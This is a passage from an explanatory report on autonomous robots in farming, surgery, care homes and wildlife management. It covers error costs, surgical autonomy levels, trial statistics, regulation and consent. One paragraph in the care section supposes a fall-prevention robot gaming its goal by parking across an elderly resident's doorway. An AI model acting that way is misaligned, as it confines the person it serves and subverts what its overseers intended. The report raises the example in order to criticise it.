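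Monarch's layoffs show the further risk that a supplier may not be there to fix a fault or send a security update. The contract should therefore state what the machine can do without the supplier's servers, who may repair it and how long updates will continue. If the supplier's support ends, a person can still drive a tractor that has a cab.

### Seventy lettuces and one person

If the grower has 70,000 lettuces per hectare and the robot mistakes 0.1 per cent of them for weeds, it destroys 70 plants per hectare. At 50 cents each, that costs €35, while one round of hand weeding in Maritan and colleagues' organic beet costs about €1,130. Most growers would accept the loss, but they should ask whether the rate is per pass or per season. At 0.1 per cent per pass, the robot would destroy about 900 plants per hectare over the 13 passes that Maritan and colleagues assume for the FD20 on the organic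 farm.

A robot also has to weigh a destroyed lettuce against a surviving weed. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), a paper on weed spraying in rice, points out that spraying a crop plant by mistake does irreversible damage, but that standard training methods and test scores treat both kinds of error alike. The grower's supplier can correct for this by using the costs. Let q be the probability that a plant is a lettuce, and suppose a surviving weed does 2 cents of damage. The robot should hoe the plant only if

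q × 0.50 < (1 − q) × 0.02

which means that q must be below about 3.8 per cent.

This method fails when the object in the crop might be a person. With even €1 million in place of the 50 cents, the robot would hoe only if the probability of a person was below 1 in 50 million, and no camera software can reliably estimate a probability that small. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would also be far too high, because if one person a year lay down in a robot's path on each of 1,000 farms, the robots would fail to recognise about one of them a year.

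The robot therefore needs protection that does not depend on classifying plants, which is much easier to provide at low speed. The FD20 originally came under a standard for driverless industrial trucks that limits it to 0.3 metres per second. If a robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it stops within about 11 centimetres from that speed, so a soft bumper mounted well ahead of the hoe can stop it before the hoe reaches a person. Orio, the other driverless machine in Kimmel and colleagues' trial, worked at 7 kilometres an hour. Under the same assumptions, it would need about 2.3 metres to stop, so it would have to detect a person before touching them.

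The grower can then treat the two errors differently:

| | Lettuce mistaken for a weed | Person lying in the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A hoeing threshold based on costs | Low speed, and a bumper and a separate person detector that each stop the wheels and hoe |
| If the robot is unsure | It compares the expected losses | It stops |
| Evidence before use | A count of dead plants in a few test beds | Staged trials of each protection, with dummies lying in different crops, clothes and weather |
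| Supervision | Photographs in the evening and a weekly count | A check of the field before work starts, and a visit to the spot before any restart |
| After a failure | An adjustment if losses exceed the agreed limit | No further work until someone has found the cause and repeated the trials |

The grower can supervise the robot's work on the lettuces from a phone, because they can correct a bad threshold the next morning. Phone supervision is too slow to protect the person, so the bumper and the detector must work without anyone watching.

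Stopping whenever there is doubt will reduce working time. If the robot stops 20 times a day for empty sacks and sheets of plastic, and each stop takes the grower three minutes, the grower loses an hour a day. The grower should clear the sacks and plastic from the field and resist the temptation to make the detector less sensitive.

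## Applying the steps to surgery, hospitals and care

Limits on speed and distance protect people less in surgery and care than on a farm, where a robot can stay away from them. A surgical robot has to cut its patient, who is usually unconscious and cannot press a stop button. Robots on wards and in care homes work within arm's reach of people who may be frail or confused. Safety therefore depends more on which decisions the robot makes and which ones a clinician has to confirm.

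### How much surgical robots decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared 49 surgical robots, some of them new versions of older ones, between 2015 and 2023. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, sorted them on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
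| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a person | 0 |

The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, is at level 1. The three robots at level 3 mill bone for a new joint, take samples from the prostate, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon decides which of the proposed actions or plans the robot may carry out, so these robots at most choose a method that a person then approves. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, though these included all three at level 3.

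*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, reports that there were still no level 4 or 5 devices in clinical use. *Surgery 4.0*, from the same month, puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine does the cutting once the surgeon has set the parameters or approved the plan. The two reviews disagree about what to count, since a laser can cut without a hand on it and still make no decisions. Lee and colleagues' scale is more useful to a hospital, because it shows which choices somebody has to check.

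Clearances since 2023 have added little autonomy. Medtronic's Hugo, which the FDA cleared in late 2025, has no AI-driven operation, according to eWeek's *Medtronic’s ‘Hugo’ Surgical Robot Receives FDA Clearance for Urological Procedures*. MedTech Dive reports that Intuitive Surgical's lung biopsy robot gained AI software that adjusts the navigation view when a nodule has moved since the scan.

### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

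In research, robots have gone further. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, let software choose each next step in part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips two tubes and cuts them. The software controlled a da Vinci robot and used two neural networks:

1. Every 3 seconds, a planner examines the five latest pictures from the camera inside the body. It predicts the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube", and whether the robot needs to correct something first. If so, it picks a correction, such as moving the right arm further to the right.
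2. The second network receives either the step or the correction, never both. Using further pictures from cameras on the robot's wrists, it produces about two seconds of movement.

The planner works like the language-model planners described earlier, except that it learned from steps and corrections that people had labelled. It decides when to move on, repeat a step or make a correction, but it is not designed to invent new steps.

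According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the training data came from about 17 hours of operations in which people steered the robot on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, and it included roughly 16,000 labelled sequences. The team's own *SRT-H* project page (2025) gives about 18,000 demonstrations. In some of these, a person deliberately made the robot miss its grasp or misaligned its grippers, then showed it how to recover.

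Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen. It completed all 17 steps on each one, and people only loaded clips and changed tools. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case the clip applier moved towards both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. The robot moved more smoothly than the one surgeon it was compared with but took 41 per cent longer. The researcher Axel Krieger told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene.

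Self-correction mattered because the planner made mistakes. It predicted the next step correctly 97 per cent of the time and made a new prediction every 3 seconds, so it would be wrong about once every 100 seconds. Many of these errors probably happened around the change from one step to the next and did no harm. The planner chose the right correction only 70 per cent of the time.

Eight successes in eight attempts are also weak evidence of a low failure rate. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 per cent. For comparison, surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 4 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show a failure rate below that at the same confidence level, the team would need about 750 operations in a row without a failure.

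The gallbladders also did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot still worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut vessel and cover the camera.

### Live animals and patients

A robot can perform much worse on real tissue than on a practice model. In *SurgVIL* (2026), a robot completed a needle task in 17 of 20 attempts on a practice pad but only 1 of 20 on pig tissue. Adding more surgical video to its training raised this to 10 of 20.

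Robots had operated on live animals before SRT-H, but with more preparation by engineers. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* recounts that in 2022 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of intestine in live pigs and stitched more consistently than expert surgeons. It relied on markers on the tissue and a special camera. In January 2026, *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* showed a learned policy grasping and stretching a live pig's bowel while a surgeon worked with another instrument, but the paper gave only examples from the live surgery, which cannot establish a success rate.

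In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrically heated cutting tool. The policy completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a joint limit stopped one arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

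With one failure in four, the true failure rate could be as high as 75 per cent. The policy was also in control for only 15 to 34 seconds per rabbit, after the surgeon had placed the instruments.

The robot did not choose its own subgoals either. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise which of four phases the operation had reached, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of control steps, so the surgeon selected each phase with a key. In simulation, the robot reached the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue in 81 per cent of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25 per cent when a program trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase.

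The cutting tool received power only if the policy's signal to activate it was strong enough twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the tool was armed and a person's interlock allowed it. These checks form a safety filter in the sense used earlier, and the jaws were closed whenever the tool was on. A common test score could mislead anyone approving such a robot. As the team retrained more of the network, its predictions matched recorded demonstrations slightly better, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

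Surgery on patients comes closest to autonomy in orthopaedics, where bone stays still and a scan shows its shape in advance. In July 2025, Monogram Technologies performed what it called the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient, in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the trial will cover 102 operations, with three months of follow-up. If none fails, that would suggest a three-month failure rate below about 3 per cent, but a badly placed implant may take years to loosen. Zimmer Biomet (2025), which was buying Monogram, said the FDA had cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025. It plans to launch the fully autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028, according to MedTech Dive.

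Reports of robots performing surgery on their own, like videos of robots weeding, need to be checked for remote human control. In July 2026, humanoid robots removed gallbladders at the University of California San Diego, but surgeons were controlling them remotely, according to the American College of Surgeons.

### Delivery, rehabilitation and care robots

Most other hospital robots choose even less than a level 3 surgical robot. Staff give a delivery robot its destination, and it chooses only its route. A rehabilitation robot guides a patient's arm or leg through exercises a therapist selected, and adjusts how much it helps. Companion robots for older people have more freedom. Some start conversations and suggest activities unprompted, although they usually cannot touch or lift anyone.

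Trials of robot-assisted training have found modest benefits. In 2019, Helen Rodgers and colleagues reported on 770 stroke patients in Britain who had lost arm function. Function improved by the agreed amount in 44 per cent of those who trained with a robot, 42 per cent of those who had usual care and 50 per cent of those who had extra sessions with a therapist. The difference between robot training and usual care could easily be due to chance.

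Evidence that robots reduce loneliness is mixed. In a 2013 trial with only 40 participants, Hayley Robinson and colleagues found that loneliness fell among residents of a New Zealand care home who spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, compared with residents who did other activities. In 2022, Irena Papadopoulos and colleagues reported on 33 care home residents in England and Japan, some of whom spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a talking humanoid called Pepper. The Pepper users' emotional well-being improved compared with usual care, but the small improvement in their loneliness was not statistically significant. The New York State Office for the Aging announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, but there was no comparison group to show how much of that was due to the robot.

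A robot's benefit can look smaller when a trial uses a good comparison. Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave 415 people with dementia in Australia either Paro, a robotic seal, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. The working seal held people's attention better than the switched-off one and gave more pleasure than usual care. The three groups did not differ on a standard measure of agitation.

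These trials were too small or too short to show whether robots cause or prevent falls. Care home residents fall about 1.5 times a year on average, so the 33 people in the Pepper trial would have had about two falls in two weeks even without the robot. Detecting a 20 per cent reduction would take roughly 235 residents in each group for a year, and more in practice because some people fall much more often than others. The trials also provide little evidence about handling errors, such as a robot gripping someone's arm too tightly, because companion robots hardly handle people. A care home that buys a robot for lifting residents needs evidence from staged lifts with weighted dummies.

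Robots can save staff time or add to their work. Foxconn estimates that its nursing robot, which hospitals in Taiwan have been testing, could cut nurses' workload by up to 30 per cent, but that is the manufacturer's figure. In a Japanese care home that James Wright studied, staff stopped using a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Karen Eggleston and colleagues surveyed Japanese nursing homes and found that those with robots employed more care workers, kept them longer and used physical restraints less. The link was strongest for monitoring devices, many of which make few choices. Homes that could afford robots may also have been better run to begin with.

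In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi described a delivery robot that staff on a maternity ward welcomed but staff on busier medical wards resented for its interruptions. A hospital should therefore test a delivery robot on its busiest ward as well as its calmest.

### Software that changes after approval

The FDA has treated every surgical robot it cleared as a moderate-risk device. For 44 of the 49 in Lee and colleagues' review, the manufacturer had to show that the robot was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and often did so without tests on patients. Each new version can then serve as the comparison for the next. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which many small changes add up to a device very different from the first, and nobody has compared the two. The cycle can be quick, as FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that a new submission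 for TMINI, a level 2 knee robot, took two months.

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each change, the tests it will run before release and the new risks the change could bring. For a robot like SRT-H, a plan could cover retraining the planner on more gallbladders, but not teaching the robot to remove an appendix, because that would be a new intended use.

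EU law sorts medical devices by risk, and an independent organisation must assess all but the lowest class. A therapeutic device falls into the highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, as in closed-loop systems. That could well include a robot that decides from camera images where to cut, so Europe might treat it more strictly than the United States has treated its predecessors. In the highest class, the independent organisation must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The Medical Device Regulation has no explicit equivalent of the American plan. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will also apply from August 2028.

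Many hospital robots fall outside these rules. A delivery robot has no medical purpose, so in Europe it comes under machinery law. A companion robot is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating agitation. A care home should check the intended purpose, because it determines what evidence the manufacturer had to collect and where the home should report an accident.

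### What incident reports miss

In 2016, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the FDA had received between 2000 and 2013. They counted 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Common problems included pieces of instruments falling into patients, electrical sparks and unintended movements. Such reports can reveal a recurring fault, such as worn insulation, but cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Michol Cooper and colleagues found eight cases in court records and news reports that had not been properly reported to the FDA.

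A poor choice by a working robot is even less likely to be reported. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary for them. If a robot clips the right tube in an awkward place and the patient later develops a leak, the surgeon may record the leak as an ordinary complication. The FDA's standard form has no field for recording whether a person or software chose the movement. A hospital that uses such a robot should therefore keep its own log of every correction, takeover and departure from the plan, including those that did no harm, and compare its complication rates with those of patients who had the same operation without the robot.

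### Consent and the surgeon's duty

A robot's choice of method may need separate consent, even though patients consent to operations without approving every movement and expect surgeons to adapt to what they find. Patients can ask a surgeon about her experience and results, but a robot's record may consist of operations on eight pig gallbladders. In the UK, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant, and about reasonable alternatives. A patient would surely want to know that software will choose some of the steps, how many people it has operated on, and who can take over. After a software update, the consent discussion should cover the new version's record.

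Consent also requires a real alternative. If the only other choice is a year's wait for a surgeon, the patient may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. The hospital can at least avoid creating this pressure by letting patients who decline the robot keep their place in the queue.

The supervising surgeon's duty to step in should depend on whether the next action can be undone. Taking over at every departure from the plan would defeat the purpose of a robot that corrects itself, and taking over mid-movement can itself cause harm. If the clip applier drifts towards the wrong tube, the surgeon can wait to see whether the planner corrects it, but must stop the robot before the clip closes. Because people often need many seconds to take over from a robot, the robot should pause before each clip or cut and wait for the surgeon to confirm.

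A surgeon who mostly supervises may also lose the skill to take over. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent. The patients may have differed between the two periods, but the result is a good reason to have surgeons perform some operations themselves every month.

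Supervision also needs a named person who is accountable. *The robotic PIANO* recommends that each automated function come with a statement of where it works, how it can fail, how it hands over control and who is accountable. Without such a statement, a surgeon who had only seconds to react could be blamed for a failure of the supplier's software, or, if the surgeon was careful, the responsibility gap described earlier could arise.

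### Wishes, safety and privacy in care

A care home might give a robot the purpose of preventing falls. An 84-year-old resident, unsteady since a stroke, wants to walk to the garden alone every evening. The robot learns that nobody falls while sitting down, so it parks across her doorway. Falls drop to zero, but she can no longer leave her room. This is specification gaming, and in many countries it could also amount to unlawful restraint.

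In 2010, Michael and Susan Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot to handle a milder conflict. It reminded people to take their medicine and had to decide when to accept a refusal and when to tell a carer. They derived its rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. The rule weighed the harm of a missed dose, the benefit of taking it and respect for the person's choice. This works for a known medicine whose effects a doctor can quantify. The walk to the garden is harder, because only the resident can judge its value to her.

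Under English law, adults do not lack the capacity to decide merely because their decision is unwise. If the resident understands the risk, the robot may warn her, switch on the path lights, offer to walk beside her and call staff if she falls, but it should never block or hold her. If dementia has taken away her ability to weigh the risk, her care team and family should decide beforehand what the robot does, because a robot should not assess anyone's capacity on the spot. For care homes worried that families will sue them after a fall, a written care plan that records her choice is better protection than a robot that confines her.

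To notice a fall, the robot has to watch her, possibly while she washes or undresses. A depth sensor that records only shapes can detect someone on the floor without storing a recognisable picture. If the supplier's remote staff can see through the robot's cameras, residents and visitors need to know. In 2022 the company Cynerio disclosed flaws in a widely used hospital delivery robot that could have let attackers drive it and look through its cameras. A robot that chooses its own subgoals also needs a limit on which rooms it may enter, since it might otherwise collect pictures nobody asked for.

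### Whether waiting costs lives

The strongest case for autonomous surgical robots is that they could operate where there are no surgeons. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that 5 billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery and that the world needed 143 million more operations a year. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* describes a role for autonomous robots in emergencies and wherever no expert surgeon is available.

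How good a robot has to be depends on the alternative. Suppose a condition kills half of those who go untreated, a robot's operation kills 10 per cent of patients and a surgeon's kills 1 per cent. Where no surgeon is available, using the robot saves 40 lives for every 100 patients. In a city hospital that has surgeons, it causes nine more deaths per 100 patients than a surgeon would. A regulator that set the same maximum failure rate everywhere would therefore either let some patients die without an operation or expose others to needless risk.

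But a place without a surgeon usually also lacks anaesthetists, nurses, blood, a reliable power supply and anyone who could take over. A da Vinci costs around $2 million, which would pay for a lot of surgical training. People with no other option also shouldn't be the test subjects for machines that wealthier hospitals will buy once the machines work. A robot may also perform worse in a new place. Yee and colleagues link their phase program's failure to the change of camera, and note that such programs are known to do worse when moved to a different hospital.

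Those who want a clinician in charge of each step can point to the same experiment, in which the surgeon's choice of phase made the operation possible. The usual objection that people stop paying attention when they have to approve everything is weaker here than in the field, because SRT-H performs only 17 steps of the operation, and only the clips and cuts are hard to undo. Asking a clinician to confirm the clips and cuts adds seconds to the operation and causes no deaths.

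For now, a clinician should confirm every irreversible step whenever one is available to do so. Hospitals can let the robot hold tissue and move the camera without confirmation much sooner, because a surgeon can usually correct a mistake there. They could drop confirmation for irreversible steps one kind at a time, once the robot's proposals have matched the surgeon's decisions in enough consecutive operations on patients. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 clips would go wrong, they would need about 3,000 clips without an error, and they would have to restart the count after any update that could affect how the robot places clips.

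## Applying the steps to environmental work

Robots in deserts, forests and seas often work out of sight and contact, and most of the harm they can do falls on animals and habitats. The danger depends mainly on whether a robot only observes or also intervenes. *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, 2017) uses the term "ecobot" for a robot that takes on a role in an ecosystem, such as a predator's. An ecobot that makes a bad choice can kill the wrong animal, while a bad choice by an observing robot usually wastes a day of measurements.

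### How a robot chooses where to sample

An automated survey robot drives parallel lines, like a lawnmower. With adaptive sampling, the robot's earlier measurements determine where it goes next:

1. The robot takes a measurement, such as how well the water conducts electricity.
2. Software updates a statistical model, which holds an estimate and a level of uncertainty for every point on the map.
3. The software scores the points the robot could visit next, for example by how uncertain each one is.
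4. The robot travels to the best point within its energy limit and measures again.

The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that nearby points have similar values. In its commonest form, after one exact measurement, the share of the original uncertainty that remains at distance d is

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ reflects how far one has to go before the water changes noticeably. If ℓ is 100 metres, only 22 per cent of the uncertainty remains 50 metres away, but 98 per cent remains at 200 metres. The robot would therefore learn much more from the farther point.

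*A Unified Experimental Architecture for Informative Path Planning* (2026) describes a real mission in which a small robot boat measured conductivity. After each sample, a server updated the model and sent the boat a new waypoint. The boat could travel at most 925 metres, which takes about 31 minutes at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second. It strayed from the ideal line where navigation was difficult but came close enough to its targets for the samples to be useful. Because the server chose the waypoints, the boat would have received no new ones if it had lost its connection.

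Underwater robots usually have no such connection. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) reports a trial off Barbados in which a laptop at the surface planned the whole path before a robot with six flippers swam it to map the seabed. Strong currents pushed the robot off the path, and the planner had not allowed for how the robot can move. A deployer should therefore plan paths that leave a margin around anything fragile.

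Adaptive sampling can also mislead people about average pollution levels. A robot that seeks out pollution takes most of its samples in dirty water, so their plain average will be too high. *Clarity-Driven Adaptive Mission Planning for a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2026), a simulation study, scores time spent in areas of interest separately from the accuracy of the whole map. A deployer who wants to know whether a lake is getting cleaner should also have the robot visit some fixed points on every mission.

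Robots that only observe can also disturb wildlife. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser cite trials in which waterbirds showed no visible reaction 80 per cent of the time when drones came within four metres, but also studies that found stress in black bears and bighorn sheep. A drone allowed to choose its own viewpoints needs a minimum distance for each species.

### What intervening robots decide in 2026

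Engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built COTSbot in 2015 to kill crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. According to QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans*, it navigates shallow reefs without a tether, detects starfish with its own cameras and injects them with bile salts. It searches a set area in straight lines and carries enough bile salts for 200 injections (ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*). Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that researchers on a boat at first checked every starfish over a link to the robot and approved each injection. They let the robot decide when to inject only later.

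Its successor, RangerBot, was ready for reef trials in August 2018, and people operate it with a tablet (QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018)). Neither robot has replaced divers. Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) reports that control still relies on trained people finding and injecting each starfish by hand.

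The Felixer, which kills feral cats in Australia, is a box that stands beside a track. *Feral cat management tool* explains that newer units use an AI camera and laser rangefinders to recognise a cat, then spray its fur with a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080. The cat licks the gel off. The device photographs everything that crosses its beam and resets itself after firing.

Eureka III, a robot still in development, is designed to hover above the Pacific seabed, recognise nodules (potato-sized lumps rich in metals) and pick them up with 16 arms. The International Seabed Authority's *Review of the environmental impact statement* (2026) describes the robot's first test, planned for four days in the third quarter of 2027 on an area of 250 by 45 metres.

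| Work | What the machine decides alone | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Killing starfish | Which objects are starfish and when to inject | Where it searches and whether it may inject unsupervised |
| Killing cats | Whether to fire | Where it stands, how strict the software is, which poison it uses |
| Planting trees by drone | Typically only how to fly the route and when to release seeds | Site, species and density |
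| Fighting fires | Usually little beyond keeping its balance or course | Where it drives and what it sprays |
| Clearing floating waste | Typically how to steer between waypoints | The area, and when to empty it |
| Collecting nodules | Which nodules to pick, if the 2027 test goes to plan | The test area and schedule |

None of these machines sets itself subgoals as freely as the weeding robot that moved the hose. In firefighting, the gap between remote-controlled robots and fully autonomous ones is still wide. Paris firefighters drove the Colossus robot by remote control at Notre-Dame in 2019. In XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition launched in 2023, teams must build systems that find and put out a fire in an area of 1,000 square kilometres within ten minutes, without human help, and leave decoy fires alone.

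### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose 1 in 100 of the animals an ecobot meets is a target, and the robot correctly identifies 99 per cent of targets and 99 per cent of other animals. Among 10,000 animals, there are 100 targets and 9,900 others. The robot kills 99 of the targets and 1 per cent of the others, which is another 99 animals. Half of the animals it kills are therefore not targets, even though its maker can truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy.

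In general, the share of kills that are correct is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of animals that are targets, s is the share of targets the robot attacks, and f is the share of other animals it attacks.

A deployer can improve the result in three ways. It can have a person confirm each kill; assume this person approves 98 per cent of the real targets and 5 per cent of the other animals. It can restrict the robot to sites where targets are more common, which here hold 60 of the targets and 540 of the other animals. Or it can raise the threshold, so that the robot attacks only 80 per cent of targets and 0.1 per cent of other animals.

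| | Targets killed | Others killed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 99 | – |
| A person confirms | 97 | 5 | 198 pictures to check, and a working link |
| Narrower sites | 59 | 5 | 40 targets are never in reach |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 10 | 20 targets escape |

Confirmation gives the best calculated result, but it only works if the animal is still there when the answer arrives. A starfish moves so slowly that a robot could record its position and return after someone has looked at the picture, whereas a cat is gone in seconds. The assumed 5 per cent is also optimistic, because a picture that the software misidentified may well mislead a person too.

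The problem gets worse as the robot succeeds and targets become rarer. With the original accuracy, 92 per cent of kills are correct when 1 animal in 10 is a target, but only 9 per cent are correct when 1 in 1,000 is a target. People should therefore set a density of targets below which the robot stops killing or needs approval for each kill.

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 30 months in an Australian desert park. The devices recorded 17,425 passes by animals and objects. They fired on 292 of the 1,144 passes by cats, and 11 times at something they should have spared: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a small marsupial) and a tumbleweed. Pedler and colleagues put the devices' specificity at 99.93 per cent, but 3.6 per cent of firings were mistakes. That share is low partly because cats made up 1 in 15 passes. Where only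 1 pass in 1,000 was by a cat, the same rates would produce about 68 wrong firings for every 26 at cats.

The trial also shows the trade-off in setting a threshold. Under the strict setting, the laser-only models fired at 20 to 23 per cent of passing cats and 0.41 per cent of passing kangaroos. Under the looser setting, they fired at 40 to 43 per cent of cats and 2.25 per cent of kangaroos. The kangaroo rates are rough because they are based on only four and five firings. Newer devices with an AI camera fired at 44 per cent of cats and made no mistakes, but over a much shorter period.

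A missed cat may come back. If a strict device fires on one pass in five and the passes are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of firing at a cat at least once in ten passes. The strict setting then mostly delays the spraying of cats. However, other animals also return, and a kangaroo that passed every day for a year would have a 78 per cent chance of being sprayed at least once.

The kangaroo would probably be unharmed. Pedler and colleagues calculate that an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to reach a dose that kills half of such animals. For a bilby, the figure is 1.5 cartridges. Choosing a poison that local wildlife tolerates can therefore protect it even when the classifier fails.

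None of the devices fired during 273 passes by people. By the method used earlier for trials without failures, this supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent, so a deployer should still keep the devices away from places people use.

Deployers can measure error rates at a site before the device kills any animals. In Western Australia, government researchers tested the Felixer with captive numbats, an endangered marsupial, and ran it in the forest in photo-only mode before loading poison (DBCA's *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023)). Cat activity then fell by up to 49 per cent over 15 weeks, according to South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*. Cats continue to hunt during the weeks or months of photo-only use, but it is the easiest way to find out how rare the targets are.

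### Weak links, lasting damage and no complaints

Deep-sea robots are harder to supervise than weeding robots, which a grower can reach in minutes, or surgical robots, which work with a surgeon beside the patient. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so people communicate with deep robots mainly by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A stop command takes about three seconds to reach a robot 4,500 metres down, and a 100-kilobyte picture takes 160 seconds to come back over a link that carries 5 kilobits per second. Nobody could approve the choices of 16 arms over such a link, so the robot has to enforce the limits itself.

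Some of the damage will outlast the people who approved it. Some animals live on the nodules, which grow only millimetres in a million years. In 2020, Tobias Vonnahme and colleagues reported that microbes were still less active in tracks a plough had left in the Pacific seabed 26 years earlier. The monitoring plan for Eureka III covers the period just after the test and then two and three years later, which is long enough to reveal early damage but too short to show whether the seabed recovers.

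Impossible Metals, the company developing the robot, says its AI avoids disturbing life it detects on the nodules. The AI would still miss anything too small or too well hidden for the cameras. Removing a nodule also removes a hard surface that animals live on, even if none were there at the time.

A wrongly injected sea creature cannot report its injury as a patient or a walker can, so the deployer has to look for mistakes. For example, it could keep a picture of every injection and have an ecologist check a few hundred chosen at random.

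It is often unclear what an undamaged ecosystem would look like. The crown-of-thorns starfish, for example, is native to the Great Barrier Reef. Xinhua's *Crown-of-thorns starfish may help coral reef diversity* (2026) reports that living coral remained after almost 75 per cent of the feeding events researchers examined, and that at low densities the starfish may help slow-growing corals by eating dominant ones. Killing every starfish would therefore be the wrong purpose. Someone has to choose a target density, and a side-effect penalty cannot replace that choice, because it also needs a baseline to measure change against.

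Natural changes also make it hard to tell whether a success is due to the robot. Cameras recorded 19 cats per 100 camera-nights in the area where Pedler and colleagues concentrated their devices, compared with 46 in the area next to it. But the team compared only these two areas, cats could move between them, and the team had used some of the devices in the comparison area the year before.

### A safe state at depth or in a fire

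An underwater robot that only cuts its motors may settle on coral or drift away with its battery and poison on board. Its safe state is usually floating at the surface, where it can transmit its position and wait for a boat. It should first withdraw its needle or release what it is holding, then move clear of any ship or ice above it and float up. It should be able to float up without power, so engineers can attach a weight with an electromagnet that releases it when the battery dies.

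A robot that stops in a fire may burn and block the crew's way out. If its hose is shielding the crew, even an orderly retreat can expose them, so if it loses contact it should keep spraying for as long as its water and position allow. Before a drone takes off over a burning forest, the crew should choose a landing spot on bare or burnt ground, because a damaged battery could start another fire, and set a maximum height that keeps the drone out of the path of firefighting aircraft.

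### Killing, consent and the robot's own footprint

Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser are optimistic about environmental robots and mainly list questions for designers and users. One is whether an ecosystem might come to depend on a robot, which would oblige whoever introduced it to keep it running indefinitely. For example, if a park releases bilbies where machines keep cat numbers down and the money then runs out, the cats could recover and eat the bilbies. The park should therefore secure funding before it releases them. Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden (2020), in *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics*, add that researchers may not notice when a change in a robot's function calls for a new ethical evaluation. For example, a team might add a spray tank to a weed-mapping drone without realising that it needs a new evaluation.

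Some people object to letting machines kill animals because nobody considers the individual animal first, a fair objection that applies equally to traps and poison baits, which are often less selective. Pedler and colleagues cite a study in the same park in which birds took 57.5 per cent of the meat baits and the foxes and wild dogs they were meant for ate none. Suffering is a stronger objection to the Felixer. Four collared cats whose deaths the researchers could time stopped moving an average of 3.4 hours after the device fired, whereas a good marksman kills at once. The cost per cat was similar for the Felixer and shooting, so people who accept culling have reason to prefer a marksman where one can do the job.

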